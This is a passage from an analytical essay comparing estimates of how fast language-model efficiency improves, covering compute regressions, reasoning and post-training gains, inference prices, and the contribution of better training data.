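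A flatter slope for large models would also weaken one of the study's main conclusions, that extra compute accounts for all of the improvement at the frontier. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, compute rose by 3.7 orders of magnitude and the log-odds of the score rose by 2.5. In the main regression, compute accounts for a rise of 2.9, more than the whole gain, and the excess is partly offset by an estimate that GPT-4.5 is unusually inefficient. With the flatter slope, compute would account for only about 1.7, or two-thirds of the gain.

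Mertens and colleagues looked for scale dependence by letting β differ between periods. β rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.77 and then 0.80, as it would if newer methods saved more in larger runs, but the increase was not statistically significant.

### The smallest model above a fixed score

The first model to score at least 15% did so in January 2023, and the data end in March 2025. The 50-fold and 8,000-fold falls in the compute of the smallest model to reach that score therefore took at most 2.2 years.

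| Measure on MMLU-Pro | Total | Window | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress shared by all developers | 7.5× | 1.6 years between period midpoints | 3.5× |
| Smallest model above 15%, major developers | 50× | 2.2 years, January 2023 to March 2025 | 5.9× |
| Smallest model above 15%, all developers | 8,000× | 2.2 years, January 2023 to March 2025 | 59× |

If the last record came before March 2025, the true rates are higher than those in the table.

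Mertens and colleagues break down the 50-fold fall from Google's Flan-UL2, which scored 16.6%, to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which scored 18.0%. Shared progress between the two periods accounts for a factor of 7.5. Based on the developer effects, Nvidia's models were generally about 10× more compute-efficient than Google's. Multiplying these gives about 75×. Dividing by about 1.3 for Minitron's slightly higher score and adjusting for small model-specific differences brings this close to 50×.

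More than half of the fall, on a logarithmic scale, therefore came from a more efficient developer taking the record from a less efficient one. Nvidia may have gained some of that advantage during the period, but the regression can't detect this because it assigns each developer a single fixed level of efficiency.

### The best of many models

Errors in compute estimates can lower a threshold record without progress, and so can the growing number of models that developers release, since one of them may happen to reach the threshold with unusually little compute. A regression on all models doesn't have this problem, because extra models don't shift the average.

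The size of this selection effect depends on how much compute efficiency varies between models. Among major developers' models, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. If the logarithms of these models' compute efficiencies are normally distributed, these percentiles lie 2.56 standard deviations apart. A factor of 41 is 1.61 orders of magnitude, so one standard deviation is 0.63 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 4.3.

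| Models released | Expected best, in standard deviations above the average | Compute saved relative to an average model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1× |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.4× |
| 50 | 2.25 | 26× |
| 500 | 3.04 | 81× |

If 5 models exist at the start of a year and 50 at the end, the best one improves by 26/5.4, or about 4.8×, even without any progress. Multiplying this by a shared rate of 3.5× a year gives 17×, nearly the MIRI study's median of 16×. The close match is luck, but the calculation shows that the selection effect can be large enough to matter. The effect fades unless the number of models keeps multiplying, since going from 50 to 500 improves the best model by only another 3.1×.

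The calculation assumes that each model's efficiency is an independent draw from the same distribution. Fine-tuned versions of one base model are not independent, so 50 entries on a leaderboard may amount to far fewer draws. It also assumes that developers were aiming for roughly the same score with all the models, and that the spread among major developers' models on MMLU-Pro carries over to other data.

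That last assumption is probably wrong for the MIRI study, which has 22 models above 40 points, released over less than eight months. If the spread were 41-fold and there were no progress, the record should fall about 16-fold from the first model to the best of the 22, but the fitted line fell only about sixfold. Either these models differ less than those of Mertens and colleagues, or the first was already unusually efficient. The second explanation is likely, because the line would start much higher without that model.

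Selection can't easily explain the 8,000-fold fall either. Removing 7.5× of shared progress leaves about 1,000×, which is nearly five standard deviations above the average. Fewer than one model in a million would be that far out. Small developers' models probably vary much more than those of major developers, and some of the small developers' compute figures may be wrong.

Whether the selection effect is a bias depends on the question. A developer who has trained a model with a twentieth of the usual compute has shown that the score is attainable with that much compute, and a government worried about who can reach that score should count the model. If the low figure comes from an error in the compute estimate or a lucky test result, nobody can repeat it. The 41× spread includes both kinds of difference, and the regression can't separate them.

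Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. With the ten models included, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the main factor. Leaving them out can hardly change an average over more than 800 models, but it could matter more for thresholds at high scores, where reasoning models are strongest and a single model can set the record.

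### Time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues reached 3.5× a year with a subtraction much like the one behind the Rosetta Stone estimate. They used METR's time horizon as the measure of capability and solved for the growth of the algorithmic multiplier *A*:

growth of ln *A* = (growth of ln horizon)/elasticity − growth of ln compute

The elasticity is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when compute rises by 1%. The team estimated it at 0.454 from models in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. They inferred most of these horizons from benchmark scores. They ran METR's tasks directly on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does. They also adjusted the compute figures for models whose size and training data were poorly balanced, which made the points fit a straight line better.

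A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.19 a year in logarithms, and dividing by the elasticity of 0.454 gives 2.62 for compute growth and algorithmic progress combined. The team's final estimate of algorithmic progress is 1.265, or 3.5× a year, which implies that compute growth accounted for about 1.35, or 3.9× a year. The 95% interval is 0.667 to 3.614, or 1.9× to 37×. Because the estimate is based on performance on software tasks, it includes gains from post-training, which the perplexity study left out. The team warns that an elasticity estimated from only two model families may not hold for others.

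The elasticity Whitfill and colleagues used makes the agreement with the perplexity study look less solid. Ho and colleagues found that a model's horizon grows as e^(3.69*C), so a *k* of 0.12 corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.44. Whitfill and colleagues therefore used nearly the same return to compute that produced 20× a year on the combined scale. They got a much lower rate because they measured slower growth in capability. In their trend since 2019, the horizon doubles every seven months, while 0.55 units a year on the combined scale corresponds to doubling about every four months. Changing only the seven months to four in their equation gives about 25× a year.

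### Before and after 2024

The difference between seven months and four may reflect a real change in the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues found a break in the growth of frontier capability around April 2024, when it rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. At their average *k*, and assuming compute grew 4.5× a year throughout, these rates correspond to algorithmic progress of about 1.8× a year before the break and 13× after.

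If so, part of the gap between the loss-based and benchmark-based estimates comes from the different years they cover.

The evidence for a break is fairly weak, however. The speed-up was 1.95×, just short of the 2× threshold the team had set for detection, and in simulations with no acceleration, their procedure still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. METR's data show a similar change in 2024, but both results depend largely on the same leading models. The conversion to 13× also takes *k* from Llama models that came out before reasoning models and assumes that it still applies to reasoning models.

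MMLU-Pro shows no such speed-up, since shared progress there was flat between the middle period and the last. Mertens and colleagues studied only non-reasoning models, whereas every model that advanced the frontier on the combined scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The two studies' results could both be explained if reasoning models account for the acceleration and progress in other models did not speed up.

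### The same compute five years apart

Epoch AI offers a simpler comparison that needs no regression on a large set of models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores much higher on MMLU, an older and easier relative of MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI used the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models to estimate how much extra compute the old methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. It found that compute efficiency rose 2× to 5× a year, or roughly 30× to 3,000× over five years.

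The two models used that compute very differently. OpenAI describes gpt-oss-20b as a mixture-of-experts model with 20.9 billion parameters, 3.6 billion of them active for each token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, all of them active, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. At the usual six operations per active parameter per token, gpt-oss-20b could have processed about 15 trillion tokens with the same compute.

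The comparison holds compute fixed and measures the gain in performance, so it is closer to frontier progress than to catch-up progress. It also averages over the years before and after 2024, which may be why it is lower than estimates from recent models alone. But it relies on one pair of models and one test, MMLU, which is a poor measure of the newer model. As Epoch AI notes elsewhere, most tests on which GPT-3 scored reasonably well were close to saturation by the time of GPT-5, and o3 reached 93% on MMLU. Near the top of a test, a large difference in compute produces only a small difference in score, so the equivalent compute is hard to estimate. gpt-oss-20b is also a reasoning model, and part of its advantage comes from compute it uses while answering, which training compute doesn't include.

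## Post-training, reasoning and the cost of running models

gpt-oss-20b owes part of its lead over GPT-3 to post-training, as well as to the compute it uses while answering. Benchmark-based estimates register both as efficiency, since they usually count only pre-training compute.

Suppose a developer needs 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training to score 30 on some test. It then finds a better post-training method that uses 10²¹ FLOP and lets a model pre-trained with 10²³ FLOP score 30 as well. The total compute needed for that score has fallen 9.9-fold, and a study that counts only pre-training compute would report 10-fold. A loss-based study would report no progress, because a model pre-trained with the same compute predicts text exactly as well as before.

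A post-training method affects the yearly rate only while it is spreading or improving. Scher's trend lines for the lowest scores start with GPT-4, which OpenAI had already tuned on instructions and human feedback. This kind of tuning raised the scores of both the first and last record-setting models, so its benefit mostly cancels out of the slope. Post-training affects the slope mainly through how much it improved between March 2023 and September 2025.

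### What single techniques are worth

The figure of 5× to 30× for individual techniques comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They measured each technique by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute a model would need to perform as well without the technique.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and worked from other researchers' published scores, so most of their figures are lower limits. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain is at least 20×. On question answering, the larger model that Toolformer beat took only seven times as much compute to train as Toolformer.

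| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pre-training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20× on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9× on many tests | None | 10× |
| Generating 100 solutions and picking the best with a trained checker | Over 26× on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200× |
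| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science and mathematics text | About 5× on science tests, over 67× on mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10× on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT, tuned on instructions and human preferences | Over 3,900× at following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

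The models in these comparisons often differ in more than the technique. GPT-3 and Toolformer's base model had different developers and training data, so some of the 20× gain may come from pre-training. The gains are also specific to certain tasks, and Davidson and colleagues could not say how large the total gain is when a developer combines several techniques.

### The jump from reasoning training

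In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg applied the same idea to OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. They used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute a GPT model would need to match o1, then divided that by the pre-training compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. The result was about 9× on GPQA Diamond.

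Ho and Berg repeated this for two sets of mathematics problems and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the later model is the earlier one with reasoning training. The results ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value around 10×. That is about the same as the 9.6× that Ho and colleagues found for the switch to transformers, although the two gains were measured differently. Ho and Berg estimate that reasoning training added less than 20% to the compute of these models, so almost all of the gain would count as improved efficiency.

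Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, Ho and Berg could split the gain. About half of it, on a logarithmic scale, was there without extended thinking, and the other half came from thinking longer, so a total gain of 10× would split into two gains of about 3× each. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Extended thinking multiplied the number of tokens by a further 10 to 20.

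The 10× estimate may be too low. Later GPT models had better pre-training recipes as well as more compute, and the fitted curve attributes some of the recipes' benefit to compute. It therefore overstates how fast scores rise with compute and understates the extra compute needed to match o1. Contaminated test data or a wrong guess about which model o1 came from could make the estimate too high or too low.

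Reasoning also helps much more on some tests than on others. About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning models did little better at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Scores improved most in mathematics, science and programming, where a computer can check the answer during training. Those subjects also make up much of the index Scher used.

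### How much of the yearly rate this can explain

A one-off gain has to be spread over the years a study covers. Scher's longest lines run for about two and a half years. A 10× post-training gain over that time is 2.5× a year, and multiplying it by 3× a year for pre-training gives about 7.5× a year. Reaching his median of 16× a year would take a total post-training gain of about 66×, which is within Ho and Berg's range but well above their central value. Reaching 60× a year would take a total post-training gain of about 1,800×.

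Anthropic's figure for post-training is already a yearly rate, given in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes. The footnote estimates that frontier models scaled up 35× a year from 2018 to May 2024, combining 4.2× from more compute, 2.8× from better algorithms and 3× from post-training. The 2.8× corresponds to the eight-month halving time. Anthropic calls the 3× an "informal estimate", and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic gives no reasoning for it. Taken at face value, it raises algorithmic progress from 2.8× to 8.4× a year, close to the 7.5× above and about half of Scher's median.

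The switch to reasoning models can't explain every fast line, however. Scher's lines for 35 and 40 points start on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, which is probably the first record-setter on both. If so, both lines began with a model that already had reasoning training, and compute still fell 26× and 17× a year, respectively. Better reasoning training could account for some of that fall.

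### Two Qwen models

Scher checked his trend against two models from the same developer, Alibaba, so differences in efficiency between developers can't account for the result.

The older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. Scher added 10% for post-training and estimated its training compute at 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about 7.5 months later, took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an eleventh as much, and clearly outscored the older model in its thinking mode. An elevenfold reduction in 7.5 months is about 47× a year, somewhat below Scher's 57× trend. The rate for equal scores would be higher, because the newer model scored better than the older one.

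Post-training can explain why the thinking version is ahead. It can't easily explain the elevenfold saving in compute, because Scher also compared the two base models, before post-training, and found their scores very close. Alibaba therefore matched its old base model with an eleventh of the pre-training compute. That comparison also uses benchmarks, though different ones, so it doesn't show whether the two base models have similar losses.

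Qwen3-30B-A3B needed less pre-training compute at least partly because it is a mixture of experts. It uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, a twenty-fourth as many as the older model. Based on Scher's compute estimate, it was trained on roughly 40 trillion tokens, a little over twice as many. Published estimates of how much compute a mixture of experts saves range from 2× to 20×, so the design could explain much of the elevenfold saving, and the training text and any training on stronger models' outputs could explain the rest. This is only one pair of models, which Scher chose partly because both were near the frontier of compute efficiency when they came out.

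The newer model cost less to train but more to run. On the Artificial Analysis tests, it generated about 60 million tokens, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. At the prices Scher found, running the tests cost between $38 and $151 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one, so the newer model cost 11 to 44 times as much.

The order reverses when we count arithmetic operations. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so 60 million tokens from a model with 3 billion active parameters take less than a third of the operations of 8.5 million tokens from one with 72 billion. Providers charge roughly the same per token for both, though Scher suspects that the small model's true cost per token is lower. Whether Alibaba traded training compute for inference compute therefore depends on whether we count dollars or FLOP.

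### Should thinking time count as progress?

A model that writes out its reasoning, checks it and starts again when it goes wrong can solve problems that a model of the same size can't solve when it answers immediately. A developer can therefore reach the same score with a smaller training run if the model writes longer answers. Training is a one-time expense, but the developer or the user pays for the longer answers every time.

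Suppose two models with 100 billion active parameters reach the same score. One took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and answers directly. The other took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but writes 10,000 extra tokens per answer, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP saved in training is enough to generate the extra tokens for 4.5 billion answers. A laboratory that wants a million answers keeps nearly all of that saving, while a service that gives a billion answers a day uses it up in less than five days.

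Scher and Shah argued over which of these cases matters. Scher compared reasoning to earlier inventions such as the transformer. Later models were more likely to use the transformer too, but nobody would leave it out of a study of algorithmic progress for that reason. He also thinks the running cost of most tasks is too small to matter for catastrophic risk, and cites a paper in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. If a malicious group can easily afford that, the main question is whether anyone can train a model capable of the attack.

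Shah replied that catch-up progress should measure the cost of getting a given benefit, and that training compute was a good stand-in for that cost until reasoning models arrived. He accepts that running costs would hardly matter if a model could do something catastrophic cheaply, but thinks current models are far from that point. He expects running costs to matter for the tasks that make models economically useful today.

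Whether to count the whole reasoning gain depends on the purpose of the estimate. A regulator who wants to know how many groups could train a model with a dangerous ability should count all of it, but a company deciding what to deploy should not. Roughly half of the gain, on a log scale, remains with extended thinking off, and there is a strong case for counting that half for either purpose. Excluding the other half reduces a 10× gain to about 3×, which lowers the combined rate over two and a half years from 7.5× a year to about 4.8×.

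The extra reasoning also gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares two OpenAI models that both scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to reach that score, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The price per token rose, but the cost of reaching the score still fell about 3× in eight months, or 5× a year. Measures of training compute don't capture this improvement.

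### What prices show

Prices give a partly independent check on the training-based rates, since they cover the extra tokens that reasoning models write. Using data from April 2024 to November 2025, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price anyone charged for them. They regressed the resulting price of the whole test against the model's score and the date to estimate how fast the price falls at a fixed score.

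The main analysis keeps only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. To isolate the effect of algorithms, the team restricted the analysis to open-weight models, whose prices include little profit margin because anyone can host them, and divided the result by the yearly improvement in hardware (about 1.4×).

| Test | Yearly fall in price, efficient models | Efficient open-weight models | After removing hardware gains | All open-weight models, after removing hardware gains |
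|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× (2.4× to 11.5×) | 4.6× | 3.2× (1.5× to 6.8×) | 0.85× |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7× (5.3× to 25.9×) | 4.7× | 3.3× (1.4× to 7.9×) | 1.9× |
| Fixing real software bugs | 4.7× (0.7× to 32×) | Too few models | Too few models | Too few models |

The ranges are 90% intervals. The 0.85× means the price of open-weight models in general fell more slowly than hardware improved (about 1.2× a year against 1.4×), so the 3× from algorithms applies only to the most efficient models. Gundlach and colleagues think the other developers had other goals, such as speed. The price also fell much faster at high scores than at low ones, by 31× a year in the top band of GPQA Diamond and 1.7× in the lowest.

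The 3× figure measures the fall in the compute needed to run a model, so it does not directly support the loss-based rate, which describes training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it next to the eight-month halving time and Amodei's guess of 4×, which also describe training. Training compute and running compute fall at different rates. Gundlach and colleagues use the rule that a model's size, and so the compute it needs per token, grows roughly as the square root of its training compute. If progress cuts the training compute needed for a given ability by 9×, the model can be 3× smaller and use 3× less compute per token.

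By that rule, a 3.2× fall in running compute corresponds to about a 10× fall in training compute, and the interval of 1.5× to 6.8× becomes 2× to 46×. That is close to Epoch AI's best guess for training, 10× with a range of 2× to 50×. The match deserves little weight, because the rule assumes that developers keep model size and training data in balance, and they can depart far from it. In the Qwen pair, active parameters fell 24-fold while training compute fell 11-fold. Better serving software also lowers prices without making training cheaper. Still, a 3× fall in prices is no evidence against a training rate well above 3×.

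The same distinction affects forecasts. Tadepalli's pooled estimate of 2.5× a year combines the 3.2× from GPQA Diamond with three training-based estimates, which he acknowledges measure something else. If the square-root rule holds, a 3× yearly gain in training efficiency corresponds to only about a 1.7× yearly fall in running costs.

The price per token has fallen much faster than the price per test. Scher's threshold method, applied to token prices, gives a median fall of 37× a year and a weighted mean of 82×. Part of the gap is probably because newer models use more tokens. Scher's prices also go back to late 2022, while those of Gundlach and colleagues start in April 2024.

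Estimates from 2026 disagree even more. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, cites Emberson and Roodman's estimate that the cost of the cheapest way to complete a task has fallen by about 13× a year since 2023. Zhu's own price index uses all the list prices he could match to benchmark scores. In that index, the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7×, between January 2025 and July 2026, with no fall in the last six months.

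Zhu could not establish any fall for completed tasks, but this doesn't refute the 13×. His token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which he applied to every earlier month, and his data include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier. The per-token result is firmer. As in the training estimates, following the cheapest model gives a much faster rate than averaging over the market.

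Prices at a fixed score also don't show how costs change at the frontier, where the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by 3× to 18× a year. On GPQA Diamond, scores among the efficient models improved by 1.30 a year in log-odds, but by only 0.68 once Gundlach and colleagues held the price of running the test constant. More expensive answers therefore accompanied about half of the progress. On the mathematics test, holding price constant reduced the rate much less, from 2.6 to 2.2.

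### Counting the compute that goes into post-training

Scher believes that post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models he studied, with exceptions such as xAI's Grok 4. No one can check this properly, and Epoch AI concluded in 2026 that there is too little public data to estimate even a trend.

Suppose the first model on a line used almost no post-training compute and the last used a share *p* of its pre-training compute. If pre-training compute fell by a factor of *f* between them, total compute fell by a factor of about *f*/(1 + *p*). This changes the rate little if the models are several years apart, but a lot if they are only a few months apart.

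| Post-training compute in the last model, relative to pre-training | Rate for 16× a year over two and a half years | Rate for Scher's 40-point line, 17× a year over under eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15× | 14× |
| 20% | 15× | 12× |
| 100% | 12× | 5.6× |

Counting post-training can also make the fall steeper, if the first model on a line was the heavily post-trained one, as Grok 4 was at the highest scores.

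Post-training compute has probably grown since those models came out. Reinforcement learning requires the model to attempt each problem many times, so it takes more compute when the model takes more compute to run. According to a September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. GPT-5 is 0.56 units ahead of GPT-4.5 on the combined capability scale. At the average return Ho and colleagues estimated, that gain would have taken about 28 times the compute.

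Part of that gain came from spending more on post-training, which a developer can't keep increasing faster than its overall budget. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports on an Epoch AI analysis of where that limit might lie. According to the heading of the GPT-5 analysis, GPT-6 probably won't use less compute than its predecessor. If post-training catches up with pre-training in size, studies that leave it out will overstate progress while it catches up, and the error in the yearly rate will shrink once the ratio of post-training to pre-training stops rising.

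## Better training data and distillation

Developers can also raise benchmark scores without lowering loss on a fixed text by changing the pre-training data. They filter web pages, sometimes with a classifier that predicts which pages will most improve a model. They also add text that resembles the tasks they care about, such as code or worked mathematics, and synthetic text written by other models. These changes need not help a model predict a Wikipedia article, so benchmark scores can rise even when loss on that text stays the same.

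### How training text changes the link between loss and scores

One loss predicts another surprisingly well. Brandfonbrener, Anand and Vyas (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found a simple relationship that holds even when one training set is entirely code and another has no code at all. For a model trained on a given text, the loss on a test, *L*_test, follows from the loss on ordinary text, *L*_text:

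*L*_test = *K* · (*L*_text − *E*_text)^κ + *E*_test

The two *E* terms are the lowest losses that training on that text can reach, and *K* and κ set the shape of the curve.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested which changes to training move this curve. They compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. Most of their own models had about 420 million parameters and used either Llama's transformer design or Mamba, a quite different design. On the tests, they measured how poorly each model predicted the correct answer after seeing the question. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had almost no effect on the curve, and switching from Llama to Mamba had little effect. Changing the training text moved the curve a lot.

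Three of their Llama models show this clearly. Each has 417 million parameters and was trained on about 8 billion tokens, using roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The table gives the models' losses, where lower is better.

| Training text | Five collections of general text, average | Five tests, average | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, web pages selected for educational content | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
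| C4, general web text | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| The Pile without copyrighted parts, a mixture of many sources | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |

The C4 and FineWeb-Edu models predict general text equally well, so a loss-based study would count the switch from C4 to FineWeb-Edu as no progress, even though the FineWeb-Edu model does clearly better on the tests. The Pile model predicts general text best, partly because the Pile is one of the five collections used to measure this, but it does much worse on the tests than the FineWeb-Edu model.

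However, MMLU accounts for more than four-fifths of FineWeb-Edu's average advantage over C4, and the C4 model is slightly better on HellaSwag. Educational pages probably resemble exam questions more than ordinary web pages do. The averages also measure loss on the correct answers rather than accuracy, and a small model can lower this loss while still choosing answers no better than chance.

Models that learned from the same text and have the same loss do about equally well on the benchmarks, whether or not they are transformers. A better architecture should therefore reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss and a given benchmark score by about the same factor, so a large difference between the two estimated rates of progress has to come from data or from something outside ordinary pre-training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention one exception, another team's finding that gradually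 adding layers to a model during training changes how perplexity translates into accuracy.

### Millidge's argument

Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of the progress forecasters credit to algorithms comes from better data. He would split AI progress into compute, algorithms and data instead of counting everything except compute as algorithmic.

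Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he says has practically the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 is still better at predicting obscure forum posts from 2008 and internet spam. Nobody tests those skills, but they would lower the loss on raw web text.

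He also points to Microsoft's Phi models, which improved a great deal at a fixed size and amount of compute, and to developers' spending on data. The training data suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it came from large AI laboratories. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including the simulated environments in which models practise tasks.

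Millidge describes his case as "theoretically just vibes", and the Qwen3 comparison is weaker than it looks. Scher's compute estimate for Qwen3-30B-A3B implies about 40 trillion training tokens, against about 2 trillion for Llama 2 70B. Extra tokens are usually counted as more compute, not better data. Unlike Llama 2, the Qwen model is also a mixture of experts, and its post-training was more advanced.

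Developers' spending on data shows that they value it, but not how much compute it saves. The saving also isn't free. Millidge guesses that spending on data may be growing 3× to 4× a year, about as fast as spending on compute. If so, part of the measured gain in efficiency comes from paying experts to write questions and answers instead of paying for chips.

He limits the claim to recent years and doesn't think it will necessarily last. He thinks architectures and training methods barely changed between 2022 and 2024, but that by 2025 reinforcement learning and a new optimizer called Muon had begun to contribute more. To settle the question, he proposes training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on both 2022 data and 2025 data, using the same compute.

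### Old recipes on new data

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast team, describes nearly this experiment. The team chose one public model recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets run from OpenWebText, which consists of pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. The team trained models using combinations of recipe and dataset, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored each model on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

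At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by 12× over six years (1.51× per year), and better model recipes reduced it by 3.7× (1.24× per year). Data therefore contributed about two-thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

The two gains must overlap considerably when measured in compute, although the team considers them mostly independent because adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. Independent savings in compute should multiply to about 44×, but moving from the 2019 model and data to the 2025 ones saved only 1.57× a year, or about 15× in total. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap in their experiments on separate improvements to the Transformer.

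Loss and test scores also disagree in some of the results. At the largest budget, GPT-NeoX's recipe had a better loss on FineWeb-Edu than GPT-2's recipe but a lower test score. The team suspects that this is noise. Models trained on the Pile scored much lower than models trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the Pile's research papers, code and legal opinions help little with multiple-choice questions about everyday English prose.

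The 1.57× a year is a benchmark-based rate, about half the best-known loss-based rate of 3× a year. Even if the loss-based rate included none of the 1.51× from data, multiplying the two would give about 4.5× a year, far below Scher's 16×.

However, this experiment may understate the role of data in recent models because it left out synthetic text and text written by experts. Most of its collections are different selections from the same archive of web pages. The experiment may also overstate the role of filtering in large models. Dwarkesh Podcast suggests that a large model has enough capacity to learn from mediocre text, while strict filtering leaves so little text that developers have to repeat it. On this account, much of the value of better model designs is that they make very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't measure.

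### Better text or better use of text

The factor of 10 that Gundlach allowed for better data in the speedrun comes from replications of GPT-2. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, matched the HellaSwag score of the largest GPT-2 model with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. OpenAI probably used about 100 billion tokens, so the reduction is 3× to 4×. For the smallest model, Karpathy needed fewer than 10 billion tokens, a reduction of about 10×.

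Gundlach attributes much of the saving to better use of data. If OpenWebText is a fair guide, OpenAI had only about 9 billion tokens of text, so a run of 100 billion tokens would have gone through it about eleven times. OpenAI also probably chose a poor balance between model size and data, especially for the smallest version. With more text and today's knowledge of that balance, it could have used much less compute even if the text were no better. Gundlach thinks better text alone reduced the compute needed by about 2× to 4×, though he finds Millidge's view more convincing for specialised tests such as FrontierMath.

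HellaSwag fits his reading, because it is the test where FineWeb-Edu gave no advantage over C4 in the loss comparison. The 12× from the recipe experiment is harder to explain this way, because that team adjusted the balance between model size and data for every combination. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply without repeats. Better text therefore seems to be worth more than 2× to 4× on some tests and much less on others.

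Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, tried to divide a larger saving into its causes. Karpathy's newer project, nanochat, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold fall breaks down as follows:

| Cause | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
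| Code that runs more efficiently on the hardware | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |

Byrnes offered these factors as one plausible breakdown of the total and did not check them closely. A factor of 8 over seven years is about 1.35× a year, slightly below the rate from the recipe experiment. Both studies rely on fairly easy tests and small models.

The comments on Byrnes's post show that the line between data and algorithms is hard to draw. One reader argues that synthetic data should count as an algorithmic improvement because a better algorithm produces it. His example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from games it played against itself. Another points out that an automatic filter selected the text in FineWeb-Edu, so developers may well include data in their "compute multipliers", Amodei's term for efficiency gains. Byrnes thinks Amodei's guess of 4× a year leaves data out.

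Whether gains from better data are labeled algorithmic progress doesn't affect an estimate of the compute needed to reach a fixed test score, because that estimate includes gains from both data and algorithms. The label matters a great deal when someone forecasts test scores from a loss-based rate, which leaves out most of the data gain.

A more substantial dispute concerns Gopher, which DeepMind trained in 2021. A commenter notes that it reached the same HellaSwag scores as two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, with about a tenth of the compute. None of the three used distillation or text aimed at the test, and Gopher even used an older rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data. The commenter concludes that DeepMind had much better methods that its paper doesn't make obvious. Byrnes replies that Gopher was trained on about 20 times as much book text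 as the other two and far more news, which could explain its lead.

Either explanation is possible, since nobody seems to have used Gopher's recipe to train a model on the other models' data. The three models also show how poorly release dates can track efficiency. In a regression of compute on date, they would be evidence that efficiency got ten times worse in two years.

### Distillation and the teacher's compute

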